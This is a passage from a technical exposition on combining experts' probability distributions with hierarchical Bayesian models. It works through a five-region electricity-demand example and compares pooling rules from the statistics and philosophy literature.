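The weights sum to 0.802 and the weighted means to 3.269, so the pooled mean is 4.08 and its standard deviation is 1.12.

Under complete pooling, E would have only a ninth of A's weight. With $\tau=2$ it has more than a third, because region A's growth rate may be a couple of points from the centre, however precisely it is forecast. As $\tau$ grows, the weights become more equal and the pooled mean approaches the simple average of 4.8. With $\tau=2$, $\mu$ would still have a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt5$, or 0.89, even if all five growth rates were known exactly.

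A normal hyperprior on $\mu$ works like a sixth source. A planner who expected a typical growth rate of about 3%, with a standard deviation of 2, would add a source at 3% with a weight of $1/2^2=0.25$. The pooled mean would fall to 3.82 and the standard deviation to 0.98.

The rule needs the whole of each distribution because two forecasts with the same mean and standard deviation can have different effects. Suppose E is undecided between two scenarios, growth near 7.2% and growth near 12.8%, each with a probability of one half and a standard deviation of 1. E's overall mean is still 10 and the standard deviation is still 3. The other four forecasts make the higher scenario very implausible, so the rule now treats E almost entirely as a source predicting 7.2%. The pooled mean rises to 4.26, and the standard deviation falls to 1.04.

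### A typical region and a new region

The standard deviation of 1.12 describes uncertainty about $\mu$. Growth in an unstudied sixth region is more uncertain, because that region will differ from the centre as well:

$$\text{standard deviation of }\theta_{\text{new}}=\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}}=\sqrt{4+1.25}=2.29.$$

Both distributions have a mean of 4.08, but the 95% range is about 1.9 to 6.3 for $\mu$ and about −0.4 to 8.6 for the new region. The probability that growth in the new region exceeds 8% is about 4%. The linear pool gave 15% for a region picked at random from the five, mainly because it used E's forecast without adjustment.

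The planner should report the distribution of $\mu$ to describe typical growth, for example when setting an average rate for a national budget. To decide how large a substation to build in one unstudied region, the planner needs the wider distribution. Neither distribution describes the five regions that already have forecasts, since each has its own evidence to combine with the consensus. When all the analysts have forecast one national figure, the planner should use the distribution of $\mu$, with an allowance for any error the analysts share.

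Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) argued in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* that reporting only the mean is highly misleading. They compared eight real trials of human albumin treatment for critically ill patients, whose results showed no sign of differing beyond chance, with 80 invented studies whose results varied widely. They constructed the invented studies to give the same estimate of the mean and the same standard error as the real trials. A doctor could expect a similar effect in a new setting if the results were like those of the real trials, but not if they were like those of the invented studies.

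The figure of 2.29 is calculated as if $\tau$ were known. If the planner estimated $\tau$ from the five forecasts, the range for a new region should be wider. Higgins and colleagues proposed replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution that has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. With five sources, the 95% range would run from about −3.2 to 11.4. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this adjustment as ad hoc.

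Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies to see how much of the population such ranges cover. With few studies, most ranges covered nearly all of it, but the average could still be close to 95%, so some ranges must have covered much less. A planner with five sources should therefore not assume that their one calculated range will contain 95% of future regions.

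### The link to random-effects meta-analysis

The weights $1/(s_j^2+\tau^2)$ are the standard ones in random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the studies' true effects to differ. If study $j$ reports an estimate $D_j$ with a standard error $\sigma_j$, the model is

$$D_j\sim N(\theta_j,\sigma_j^2),\qquad \theta_j\sim N(\mu,\tau^2).$$

Suppose the study had instead reported a posterior computed from a flat prior on $\theta_j$. This would be a normal density with mean $D_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. As a function of $\theta_j$, it is the same curve as the likelihood, because the normal density depends on $D_j$ and $\theta_j$ only through their squared distance. Every integral in the rule is then identical to the one in the meta-analysis, so in this case the two methods agree on both $\mu$ and $\tau$. Complete pooling corresponds to fixed-effect meta-analysis.

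A planner with five normal forecasts can therefore use ordinary meta-analysis software, entering the forecasts' means as estimates and their standard deviations as standard errors. The rule of Blomstedt and colleagues gives a different result when the distributions are not normal, as with E's two scenarios, or when they include prior knowledge that did not come from data.

### Jeffrey's rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed another way to learn from uncertain evidence in the 1950s and 1960s. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, recount his standard example, an observation made by candlelight. Someone who glimpses an object in poor light does not become certain of its colour but does change the probabilities of the possible colours. Jeffrey's rule works out the conclusion that would follow from each possibility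 and averages these conclusions using the new probabilities. For the planner, it gives

$$q_J(\varphi)=\int p(\varphi\mid\theta_1,\dots,\theta_J)\prod_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j(\theta_j)\;d\theta_1\cdots d\theta_J.$$

Jeffrey's rule averages complete posteriors, whereas the rule of Blomstedt and colleagues averages the likelihoods first and applies Bayes' rule once. With only one source and a flat prior on $\mu$, the two give the same answer. With all five forecasts, Jeffrey's rule gives a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. It keeps every forecast as stated, so region E's forecast stays at 10 however strongly the other four suggest that it is too high.

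*Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) studies what happens when evidence arrives in stages. In its example, one of four equally likely defendants, a, b, c and d, is a thief. Defendants a and b are left-handed, and a and c are women. Evidence first gives a probability of 0.8 that the thief is left-handed, and further evidence gives a probability of 0.7 that the thief is a woman. Jeffrey's rule changes the four probabilities from 25% each to 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and then to 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%. The reverse order gives the same result, because the evidence about handedness does not change the probability that the thief is a woman, and vice versa. Diaconis and Zabell proved that order is irrelevant exactly when neither piece of evidence changes the probabilities that the other one resets.

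That condition fails in a hierarchical model, where learning about one region changes one's belief about the others. Suppose the planner has only A's forecast of 2 and D's forecast of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner applies Jeffrey's rule to A's forecast and then to D's, the mean of $\mu$ is 3.67. In the opposite order it is 3.33. The rule makes the belief about the latest region match its forecast exactly, which changes the belief about the earlier region. When two analysts forecast the same region, the later forecast replaces the earlier one.

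The rule of Blomstedt and colleagues gives a mean of 3.5 in both orders, because each source contributes a factor that depends on $\varphi$ and not on the planner's current belief, and the factors can be multiplied in any order. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces the underlying point to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who told Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a new probability reflects all the evidence to date and not just the latest piece. In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field isolated the new evidence's contribution by taking the ratio of the new odds to the old odds. Jeffrey's updates also give the same result in either order if each piece of evidence keeps the same ratios whichever comes first.

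The five forecasts make more sense as separate pieces of evidence, which is how Blomstedt and colleagues treat them, than as the planner's final beliefs about the regions. There is a serious argument for Jeffrey's rule, which would treat them as final beliefs. Munk and colleagues recommend it whenever the evidence takes the form "the distribution of this quantity is such and such", which is how an analyst would normally state a forecast. But they also prove that the rule can be inconsistent with the model. When several quantities depend on a shared unknown, no joint model can reproduce independent distributions for them. The five regions all depend on $\mu$, so five independent forecasts cannot all be the planner's final beliefs.

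### Averaging the logarithm of the likelihood

Another objection concerns the averaging itself. Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning*, consider how to update on a whole distribution and prefer to average the logarithm of the likelihood:

$$\exp\left(\int \log p(\theta_j\mid\varphi)\;\pi_j(\theta_j)\,d\theta_j\right).$$

Their main reason is that this expression is largest when the population distribution $p(\theta_j\mid\varphi)$ is closest to $\pi_j$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The plain average lacks this property. With ten sources at 80%, the log version peaks at $\varphi=0.8$, whereas the plain average peaks at $\varphi=1$. The updated belief under the log version is Beta(10,4), with a mean of 0.71, the same as if eight sources had answered a definite yes and two a definite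 no.

Which average is appropriate depends on what the 80% describes. Tolpin and colleagues consider, for example, a hospital that publishes only summary statistics to protect its patients' privacy. If 80% of a large group of patients have a symptom, the distribution is itself a known fact, and a share near 0.8 is the natural conclusion. The analyst's 80% instead describes uncertainty about a single region, which will either break its record or not. Tolpin and colleagues also draw this distinction, noting that in their setting the observation is the distribution, and it is certain.

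The difference is clearest when all ten sources answer 50%. The log version gives Beta(7,7), which is much more concentrated around one half than the prior. That is right if the answer was yes in half of each source's cases, but wrong if the sources said 50% because they had no idea.

For normal distributions with a fixed population variance, Munk and colleagues show that averaging the logarithm gives the same result as observing the mean exactly. The planner would then ignore the standard deviations of all five forecasts, which is the naive method that did badly in the simulation with 12 time series. The three rules give different answers for the same forecasts, with $\tau=2$ and a flat prior on $\mu$:

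| Rule | Mean of $\mu$ | Standard deviation of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average the likelihood (Blomstedt and colleagues) | 4.08 | 1.12 |
| Average the posteriors (Jeffrey) | 4.80 | 1.20 |
| Average the logarithm of the likelihood | 4.80 | 0.89 |

Munk and colleagues also compared the three approaches in a simulated school experiment. A student drops a ball from a height of one metre, reads 0.43 seconds on a stopwatch, trusts the time to within about 0.03 seconds, and uses it to estimate gravitational acceleration. They set the problem up so that Jeffrey's rule was correct. The averaged likelihood, in a form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl called virtual evidence, gave a fairly similar answer, and both put reasonable probability on the true value of 9.81 metres per second squared. Averaging the logarithm gave a much narrower distribution that almost excluded the true value. The example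 has only one observation, so it gives no reason to prefer the rule of Blomstedt and colleagues to Jeffrey's, but it does show that treating an uncertain reading as exact can make an estimate badly overconfident.

### Computing the result from samples

The planner can do the normal example on a calculator. Real sources often supply a few thousand samples from a distribution that has no formula, and $\tau$ is usually unknown. Blomstedt and colleagues then use this procedure:

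1. For each source, fit a standard density $\hat\pi_j$, such as a normal, to the samples.
2. Put the fitted densities into the hierarchical model and draw many joint samples of $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_J$ and $\varphi$ with general-purpose software. Blomstedt and colleagues use a program called Stan.
3. Give each joint sample a weight to correct for the fitting in step 1. The weight is proportional to $\prod_j \pi_j(\theta_j)/\hat\pi_j(\theta_j)$, where a smoothed version of the source's own samples can supply $\pi_j$.
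4. Draw a new set of samples from the old one, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.

The values of $\varphi$ in the final set represent the pooled belief. The fitted density must be above zero wherever the source's own density is above zero. Otherwise, step 2 would draw no samples from the missing region, and no weight could restore it.

The reweighting becomes unstable when there are very many sources, each local quantity has many dimensions, or the fitted densities are poor approximations. The weight is a product with one ratio per source, so small errors compound. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3, a moderate misfit. With five sources, 10,000 weighted samples are worth roughly 6,400 unweighted ones. With 100 sources they are worth about one, because a single sample has nearly all the weight. Blomstedt and colleagues suggest smoothing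 the largest weights as a possible remedy. Someone who needs only $\varphi$ can skip the fitting and estimate each integral directly by averaging $p(\theta_j\mid\varphi)$ over source $j$'s samples, but must repeat the averaging for every value of $\varphi$ that the algorithm tries.

The 2016 version of the method, in *Bayesian inference in hierarchical models by combining independent posteriors*, treated the samples themselves as data. Done directly, this would be a mistake, because a source could make its distribution look more certain just by running its computer for longer. The 2016 method therefore raises the likelihood of a source's $L$ samples to the power $1/L$, so that together they count as one observation:

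$$l^*(\psi_j)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\left[f^*(\theta^*_{jl}\mid\psi_j)\right]^{1/L}.$$

Here $\theta^*_{jl}$ is the $l$-th sample from source $j$, $\psi_j$ is the mean of that source's distribution, and $f^*$ is a standard density fitted to the samples. This formula also averages logarithms, but it uses the source's own density, whose width is $s_j$, rather than the population's. The standard deviations therefore still affect the result, which for normal forecasts is the same as under the 2019 rule, including the 4.08 in the planner's example.

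The main purpose in 2016 was speed, since separate computers could analyse the sources at the same time. In a test on weekly cheese sales in 88 shops, fitting the full hierarchical model took about an hour, while the separate analyses took about five seconds per shop and combining them took another five seconds. In a simulation with ten sources and five observations each, the error of the combined estimates was 1.69, against 1.68 for the full model.

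The shortcut was less accurate when the local quantities were variances. With 20 sources and five observations each, its mean squared error was 54.9, compared with 40.4 for the full model. With 30 observations each, the errors were nearly equal, at 25.6 and 25.2. Each separate analysis had started from its own prior, which matters more when a source has little data.

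## Pooling the experts' medians and widths instead

The rule of Blomstedt and colleagues suits five analysts who each studied a different region. Suppose instead that all five forecast the same national figure from much the same evidence. Their standard deviations then mostly reflect things none of them can know yet, such as how cold next winter will be, and combining their forecasts doesn't make the winter more predictable. The planner may prefer to ask what a typical expert believes, including how uncertain that expert is.

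A different kind of hierarchical model answers that question. Its data are the median and width of each expert's distribution, with one population for the medians and another for the widths. Wilson and colleagues built their model on quantiles because experts usually find it easier to state a few than to draw a whole curve. The 5% quantile is the value that the unknown has a 5% chance of falling below, and the median is the 50% quantile. Analyst A's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 0.36, 2 and 3.64.

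### Separate hierarchies for medians and distances

Expert $j$ states a lower quantile $L_j$, a median $M_j$ and an upper quantile $U_j$. Without groups of experts, which would add a middle level to each line, the model is

$$M_j\sim N(\mu,\,v),$$

$$\log(M_j-L_j)\sim N(\delta_1,\,v_1),$$

$$\log(U_j-M_j)\sim N(\delta_2,\,v_2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the consensus median and $v$ is the variance of the experts' medians around it. The second and third lines do the same for the logarithms of the distances from the median to the lower and upper quantiles. The decision maker supplies priors for all six parameters. The pooled quantiles are then

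$$M=\mu,\qquad L=\mu-e^{\delta_1},\qquad U=\mu+e^{\delta_2}.$$

Working with the logarithms of the widths keeps the pooled quantiles in order, because $e^{\delta}$ is positive whatever the value of $\delta$. Giving $L_j$, $M_j$ and $U_j$ a normal hierarchy each would be simpler, but the pooled quantiles could then be in the wrong order. If the planner did this with the five forecasts and drew the three pooled quantiles independently, the 95% quantile would be below the median in about 14% of draws, and the 5% quantile would be above the median in about 6%. Logarithms also compare widths by ratio, so an expert who is twice as uncertain as the consensus is as unusual as one who is half as uncertain.

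Wilson and colleagues use two distances rather than the single range $U_j-L_j$ so that the model can account for skewness. An expert who thinks growth could be far above the median but not far below it has a long upper distance and a short lower one, and the range alone would not show this.

The true growth rate does not appear in the three lines. They describe only what experts report, so this model cannot detect a shared error either. The first line also uses the same variance $v$ for every expert, so E's median counts as much as A's.

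### The five forecasts as opinions about one figure

For a normal forecast the median equals the mean, and both distances are 1.645 standard deviations. The planner can therefore do the calculation with the standard deviations themselves. With flat priors, the consensus median is the plain average of the five medians, 4.8. The typical width is the geometric mean of the standard deviations, because the model averages their logarithms:

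$$(1\times1\times2\times1\times3)^{1/5}=1.43.$$

The consensus median is itself uncertain. The five medians have a sample variance of 9.7, so their average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9.7/5}=1.39$. The pooled distribution has to cover both the uncertainty of a typical expert and the uncertainty about where the typical expert's median lies:

$$\sqrt{1.43^2+1.39^2}\approx2.0.$$

The pooled forecast is therefore 4.8 with a standard deviation of about 2.0, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 8.8.

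This plug-in calculation treats the estimates of $v$ and the typical width as exact. Five medians don't determine a variance well. With flat priors on $\mu$ and $\log v$, the posterior for $\mu$ is a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1.97 rather than 1.39, which raises the combined figure to about 2.4. The typical width is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0.9 to 2.2.

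The result's standard deviation lies between those of two simpler ways of averaging. The linear pool also has a mean of 4.8, but its standard deviation is 3.3, because its variance includes the whole scatter of the analysts' means. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the five 5% quantiles, then of the five medians, and so on. For normal forecasts this gives another normal distribution, here with a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, explains that quantile averaging is sharper because disagreement about the mean widens only the linear pool. The median-and-width model includes a fifth of the variance of the medians, to account for the uncertainty in estimating the consensus from five opinions.

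*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) warns that averaging quantiles can give too narrow a result when the experts' distributions are too narrow. The median-and-width model has the same weakness, because its typical width comes directly from the widths the experts state. Hartley and French therefore widen overconfident experts' intervals before pooling.

### Rescaling through the decision maker's prior

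A panel often answers questions on very different scales, such as a leakage rate in litres per second and a number of dams. Each scale would need its own priors. Wilson and colleagues avoid this with a device from Wiper and French (1995), which uses the decision maker's prior as a ruler. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of that prior, so that $F(x)$ is the prior probability of a value below $x$, each elicited quantile $Q$ becomes

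$$Z=\log\frac{F(Q)}{1-F(Q)}.$$

$F(Q)$ lies between zero and one, so its log odds can take any real value. The analyst fits the hierarchical model to the $Z$ values and then reverses both steps. This keeps the pooled quantiles within the range that the prior allows, so a normal distribution for the medians is reasonable even when the quantity is a percentage.

When no real decision maker can supply a prior, Wilson and colleagues suggest a uniform prior over all the values the experts considered plausible in the first round of questioning. For the planner, this might be 0 to 16, the span of the five 95% ranges. A's median of 2 is one eighth of the way along that span, so its $Z$ value is $\log(0.125/0.875)=-1.95$. The $Z$ values of the five medians average −0.96, which converts back to a growth rate of 4.4%.

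| Prior used as the ruler | Pooled 5% quantile | Pooled median | Pooled 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Uniform from 0 to 16 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 7.4 |

These are again plug-in values, which don't yet allow for uncertainty in the consensus. They differ because the transformation stretches the ends of the range. A's forecast is symmetric in percentage points, but on the new scale its lower distance is 1.84 and its upper distance is 0.73. A much wider uniform prior, from −20 to 30, would return the median to 4.8. Even a prior that favours no value within its range can therefore shift the result, so an analyst should try more than one prior. The range must also contain every elicited quantile, because a value outside it would have an infinite $Z$.

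Priors that look vague on the new scale can be odd on the original one. In the embankment dam study, Wilson and colleagues gave the consensus median a normal prior on the $Z$ scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. This puts about 65% of the probability within 1% of one end of the range or the other. It does little harm, because even five experts' medians almost completely outweigh such a diffuse prior.

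### From three quantiles to a density

Pooled quantiles don't determine a full distribution, so the analyst also has to choose a shape. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) considers an expert whose median and quartiles are those of the standard normal distribution. A normal curve fits these three values exactly, but so does a Cauchy distribution, which has far thicker tails. The choice matters most for rare outcomes. The probability of a value above 3 is 0.13% under the normal and about 7% under the Cauchy.

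Wilson and colleagues chose the shifted log-logistic distribution, which can be symmetric or skewed in either direction. Its quantile function, which returns the value at cumulative probability $p$, is

$$F^{-1}(p)=M+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right].$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ sets the skewness. When the outer quantiles are the 5% and 95% ones, both parameters follow directly from the two distances $D_1=M-L$ and $D_2=U-M$:

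$$\gamma=\frac{\log(D_2/D_1)}{\log 19},\qquad \sigma=\gamma\,\frac{D_1D_2}{D_2-D_1}.$$

The 19 is the odds at the 95% quantile, 0.95/0.05. If the distances are equal, $\gamma$ is zero and the curve becomes the logistic distribution, which looks like a normal curve with slightly thicker tails.

Suppose the pooled quantiles are 2, 4 and 10. The upper distance is three times the lower one, so $\gamma=0.37$ and $\sigma=1.12$. This distribution has a lower bound at $M-\sigma/\gamma=1$, so it gives no probability to growth below 1%. Wilson and colleagues point out that such a bound is often desirable. But the formula produces it, rather than anything an expert said, and they suspect that such a bound caused an odd tail on one of the dam questions. The opposite tail can be very thick. If one distance is more than about 4.4 times the other, the variance is infinite, and the analyst should report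 quantiles instead of a standard deviation.

Because $\mu$, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are uncertain, the analyst draws many versions of the three quantiles and takes one value from each resulting curve:

1. Draw $\mu$, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ from their joint posterior. Wilson and colleagues use a Markov chain Monte Carlo program, which produces samples from a posterior that has no simple formula.
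2. Compute $L$, $M$ and $U$ from them, and reverse the rescaling if there was any.
3. Compute $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ from the three quantiles.
4. Draw a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and record $F^{-1}(u)$.

One pass might produce the quantiles 3.5, 5.5 and 8.1. With $u=0.8$, the recorded growth rate is 6.6%. The recorded values from thousands of passes make up the pooled distribution, which is a mixture of many shifted log-logistic curves but is not itself shifted log-logistic. The formulas for $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ save a lot of computing because the program would otherwise have to fit a curve numerically on every pass.

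Hartley and French use a split normal distribution instead, which joins the left half of one normal curve to the right half of another at the median. The two standard deviations are $D_1/1.645$ and $D_2/1.645$, so the curve matches all three quantiles. They rejected a single normal curve because it would make every expert's distribution symmetric. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) proposed spreading the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles and adding exponential tails. Hartley and French rejected this too, because it puts very little probability near the median.

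The density of a split normal jumps at the median, where its two halves join. For the quantiles 2, 4 and 10, the density is 0.33 just below 4 and 0.11 just above. Rescaling the halves to the same height would remove the jump, but the left half would then hold a quarter of the probability instead of half, and the median would move from 4 to about 5.6. Hartley and French accept the jump to keep the median in place, because they correct the experts' widths on the assumption that their medians need no correction.

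Their model also pools the widths by ratio. Each side of the distribution has a precision, and the ratio between the precisions at neighbouring levels of the hierarchy follows a gamma distribution. To get one pooled distribution, they draw triplets of a median and two precisions, fit a split normal to each triplet, and sample from those split normals. When the quantity has limits, as a percentage does, they cut off the part of the distribution outside the limits and rescale the rest.

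The experts in Hartley and French's Arkansas health insurance study each gave five quantiles, so Hartley and French could check whether the choice of quantiles matters. They fitted the model once with the 5% and 95% quantiles and once with the quartiles, correcting for overconfidence each time. The two pooled cumulative curves never differed by more than 0.04 on the question about adolescents' check-ups, and the largest gap on any of 18 questions was 0.16. A gap of 0.16 could change a decision that depends on whether growth passes a threshold, though Hartley and French call such differences incredibly small.

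Interval width matters more to an analyst who wants a guarantee without modeling the experts. In *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, Song, Wang and Kong (2026) looked for the guess about a bounded quantity with the smallest worst-case squared error relative to someone who knows everything the experts know. They assumed only that each extra expert adds less information as the panel grows. With five experts, the intervals are useful in this sense only if their stated coverage is below about 45%. For the usual 90% intervals, the best worst-case guess is the middle of the allowed range, whatever the experts report. This standard is very cautious, and a planner who accepts a hierarchical model has already assumed more about how the experts' reports relate to one another.

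### What a wide forecast does to the answer

The rule of Blomstedt and colleagues treats a large standard deviation as a sign of a poor measurement and gives that source less weight. The median-and-width model treats it as an opinion about how uncertain the quantity is, and it raises the typical width. The two methods therefore react differently when the panel changes. The middle column below gives the belief about $\mu$ under their rule with $\tau=2$, and the right-hand column gives the plug-in result for medians and widths.

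| Panel | Forecasts as uncertain observations: mean (standard deviation) | Medians and widths: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| A to D only | 3.4 (1.2) | 3.5 (1.4) |
| All five | 4.1 (1.1) | 4.8 (2.0) |
| E's standard deviation is 6, not 3 | 3.7 (1.2) | 4.8 (2.2) |
| All five plus a sixth analyst at 4.8 with standard deviation 20 | 4.1 (1.1) | 4.8 (2.5) |
| All five standard deviations doubled | 3.8 (1.5) | 4.8 (3.2) |

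The sixth analyst's forecast contains very little information. Under the rule of Blomstedt and colleagues it has almost no effect, which is right if each forecast is based on separate evidence, since an uninformative study shouldn't weaken the informative ones. In the median-and-width model it widens the pooled distribution by a quarter. That is reasonable if the sixth analyst has the same information as the others and believes that they underestimate how unpredictable demand is, but not if the analyst has never studied electricity.

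Suppose all five analysts gave the same forecast, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\tau=0$, which such close agreement would suggest, the rule of Blomstedt and colleagues gives a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt5$, or 0.89. The median-and-width model gives 2. If each analyst surveyed a different sample of customers, 0.89 is correct and the median-and-width model ignores most of the evidence. Its answer of 2 is correct if they all copied one projection. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the planner has to find out how the analysts produced them.

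The median-and-width model is also unsuitable when the widths reflect real differences in knowledge. If D had nearly complete meter readings and forecast 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the consensus median would still be 4.8. Weighting by stated precision would rightly give D's forecast most of the weight. But stated precision can be a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for expert 1 in the Arkansas study, and equal weights for the medians protect against this.

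When the five forecasts are for separate regions, the planner should return to treating them as uncertain observations. A typical analyst's uncertainty about one region gives little information about growth in a typical region. The median-and-width model also cannot revise E's forecast. It treats the median of 10 as an exact record of what E said, so it has no unknown growth rate for region E that the other four forecasts could help estimate.

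## How each source's own distribution moves toward the consensus

The planner also wanted to know whether the forecast for any one region should change given the other four. To revise source $j$, Blomstedt and colleagues multiply its own density by the density that the other sources imply for $\theta_j$, and rescale the product to have an area of one:

$$\pi_j^*(\theta_j)\;\propto\;\pi_j(\theta_j)\int p(\theta_j\mid\varphi)\,q^*_{-j}(\varphi)\,d\varphi.$$

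Here $q^*_{-j}$ is the belief about the consensus pooled from every source except $j$, so the integral is the forecast the planner would make for region $j$ without hearing from analyst $j$.

For region E with $\tau=2$, the other four forecasts give a population centre of 3.45, with a standard deviation of 1.17. Adding the variation between regions gives a forecast for region E with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2.32. Analyst E's own forecast is 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Multiplying the two densities gives a revised forecast of 5.90 with a standard deviation of 1.83.

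Blomstedt and colleagues also describe this calculation as passing messages along a tree, with the consensus at the root and the sources as leaves. Each leaf sends the root one factor, which is its evidence about $\varphi$. The root combines the hyperprior with the factors from every leaf except $j$ and sends the result to leaf $j$.

### Why the source's own forecast is left out

If the planner multiplied E's density by a prediction that already included E's forecast, the same evidence would count twice, and the revised mean would be 6.26 instead of 5.90. Suppose instead that A is the only analyst and the planner has a flat prior on $\mu$. A's forecast of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 then implies a population centred on 2. Multiplying A's forecast by that population's prediction would cut the standard deviation to 0.95, even though the planner has no other evidence. The correct rule uses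 only the prediction from the other sources, which is flat here, so A's forecast stays as it was.

### The normal case

With normal distributions there is a shortcut that avoids recomputing the pool for each source. Suppose first that the planner knows $\mu$. Two normal densities then describe region $j$, the analyst's forecast with variance $s_j^2$ and the population with variance $\tau^2$. Their precisions add, so the mean and variance of $\theta_j$ are

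$$(1-B_j)\,m_j+B_j\,\mu\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-B_j)\,s_j^2,\qquad\text{where}\quad B_j=\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\tau^2}.$$

The shrinkage factor $B_j$ is the fraction of the distance to the consensus that source $j$'s mean moves. It is close to zero when the forecast's uncertainty is small compared with the differences between regions, and close to one when the forecast is vague or the regions are nearly identical.

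The planner does not know $\mu$ exactly, so the last step averages over the pooled belief about it. The mean keeps the same form, with the pooled mean $\hat\mu=4.08$ in place of $\mu$. The variance gains a term for the uncertainty about the consensus:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta_j)=(1-B_j)\,s_j^2+B_j^2\operatorname{Var}(\mu).$$

For region E this is $2.77+0.60=3.37$, which gives the standard deviation of 1.83.

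| Analyst | Stated mean | Stated standard deviation | $B_j$ | Revised mean | Revised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.42 | 0.92 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 3.22 | 0.92 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 4.04 | 1.52 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 4.82 | 0.92 |
| E | 10 | 3 | 0.69 | 5.90 | 1.83 |

The shortcut gives the same answer as the longer calculation, even though E's forecast helped to determine the pooled mean of 4.08, because it puts less direct weight on that forecast. When the planner leaves E out of the pool, E's own forecast gets 37.4% of the weight in the revised mean. In the shortcut, it gets 30.8% directly and another 6.6% through E's share of the pooled mean.

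E's forecast moves by 4.1 points, ten times as far as A's, because it is imprecise and far from the consensus. C's forecast has the second-largest shrinkage factor but barely moves, since its mean was close to the consensus of 4.08. If E had been as precise as A, with a standard deviation of 1, its revised mean would be 8.97. The probability that region E's growth exceeds 8% falls from 75% in the analyst's forecast to 13% in the revised one, which could change the size of the substation the planner orders.

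These figures depend heavily on $\tau$. E's revised mean would be 4.4 if $\tau$ were 1 and 8.0 if it were 4, so a planner who is unsure about $\tau$ should average over its plausible values.

The revision can also change a distribution's shape. If E's distribution is split evenly between growth near 7.2% and growth near 12.8%, the revision lowers the probability of the higher scenario to about 0.3% and the mean to 6.6%.

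The revised means have a standard deviation of 1.4, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 2 that the model assumes for the regions' actual growth rates. Each revised mean is a cautious estimate for its own region, so a planner who wants to know how many regions will have extreme growth should use the full revised distributions.

Adding sources narrows the revised distributions only up to a point. Blomstedt and colleagues show that as the number of sources grows, the pooled belief about $\varphi$ typically concentrates on a single value, but source $j$'s revised density approaches its own density multiplied by the population's. Data from other regions can determine the population distribution precisely, but not region A's position within it. With unlimited regions, A's standard deviation would fall from 0.92 to 0.89 and E's from 1.83 to 1.66.

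All this assumes each analyst covers a separate region. If they all forecast one national figure, the planner has little use for a revised estimate of each $\theta_j$.

### Twelve short time series

Blomstedt and colleagues tested the revision on the 12 simulated time series from their comparison of pooling methods. Each series followed a second-order moving-average process, or MA(2), in which every value is a new random shock, plus $\theta_1$ times the previous shock, plus $\theta_2$ times the one before that. The true $\theta_1$ varied between 0.4 and 0.8 across series, and $\theta_2$ was roughly 0.4 lower than $\theta_1$.

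They computed each posterior with approximate Bayesian computation, which needs a simulator but no formula for the likelihood. The program draws parameters from the prior, simulates a series with them, and keeps them if the simulated and real series have similar autocovariances. These measure how closely each value in a series follows the values one and two steps earlier. With only ten observations per series, the 12 posteriors were wide.

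The comparison was a conventional random-effects meta-analysis with the same population model and hyperprior. Its inputs were each series' point estimate and the estimated error in it.

The two methods performed similarly for the centre of the population, and both avoided the overconfidence of complete pooling. The naive method fell in between.

On the individual series, the revised posteriors moved toward the consensus and concentrated more accurately around the true values than the originals had, while many of the random-effects posteriors were biased and concentrated away from the true values. Both methods used the same population model, so the difference must come from their inputs. This is probably because a point estimate from ten observations can be very wrong, while the original posteriors also included a prior that confined the parameters to a permitted triangle.

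The experiment was favourable to shrinkage because the true values of $\theta_1$ covered only a tenth of the range that the prior allowed. The series were therefore alike, and information from one was useful for the others. Blomstedt and colleagues plot the results but give no numbers for the average error, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

### Four tuberculosis outbreaks

Their real application concerned the outbreaks in San Francisco, Estonia, London and the Netherlands. The quantities of interest were two reproductive numbers, $R_1$ for patients who comply with treatment and $R_2$ for those who do not. A reproductive number is the average number of people one case goes on to infect.

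The data were genetic fingerprints of the bacteria, which identify cases in the same chain of infection. Blomstedt and colleagues summarised each outbreak with six statistics, such as the size of the largest cluster and the proportion of cases whose strain matched no one else's. The original San Francisco study had also used the timing of cases in the largest cluster, which made the parameters easier to estimate, but the other data sets lacked this information.

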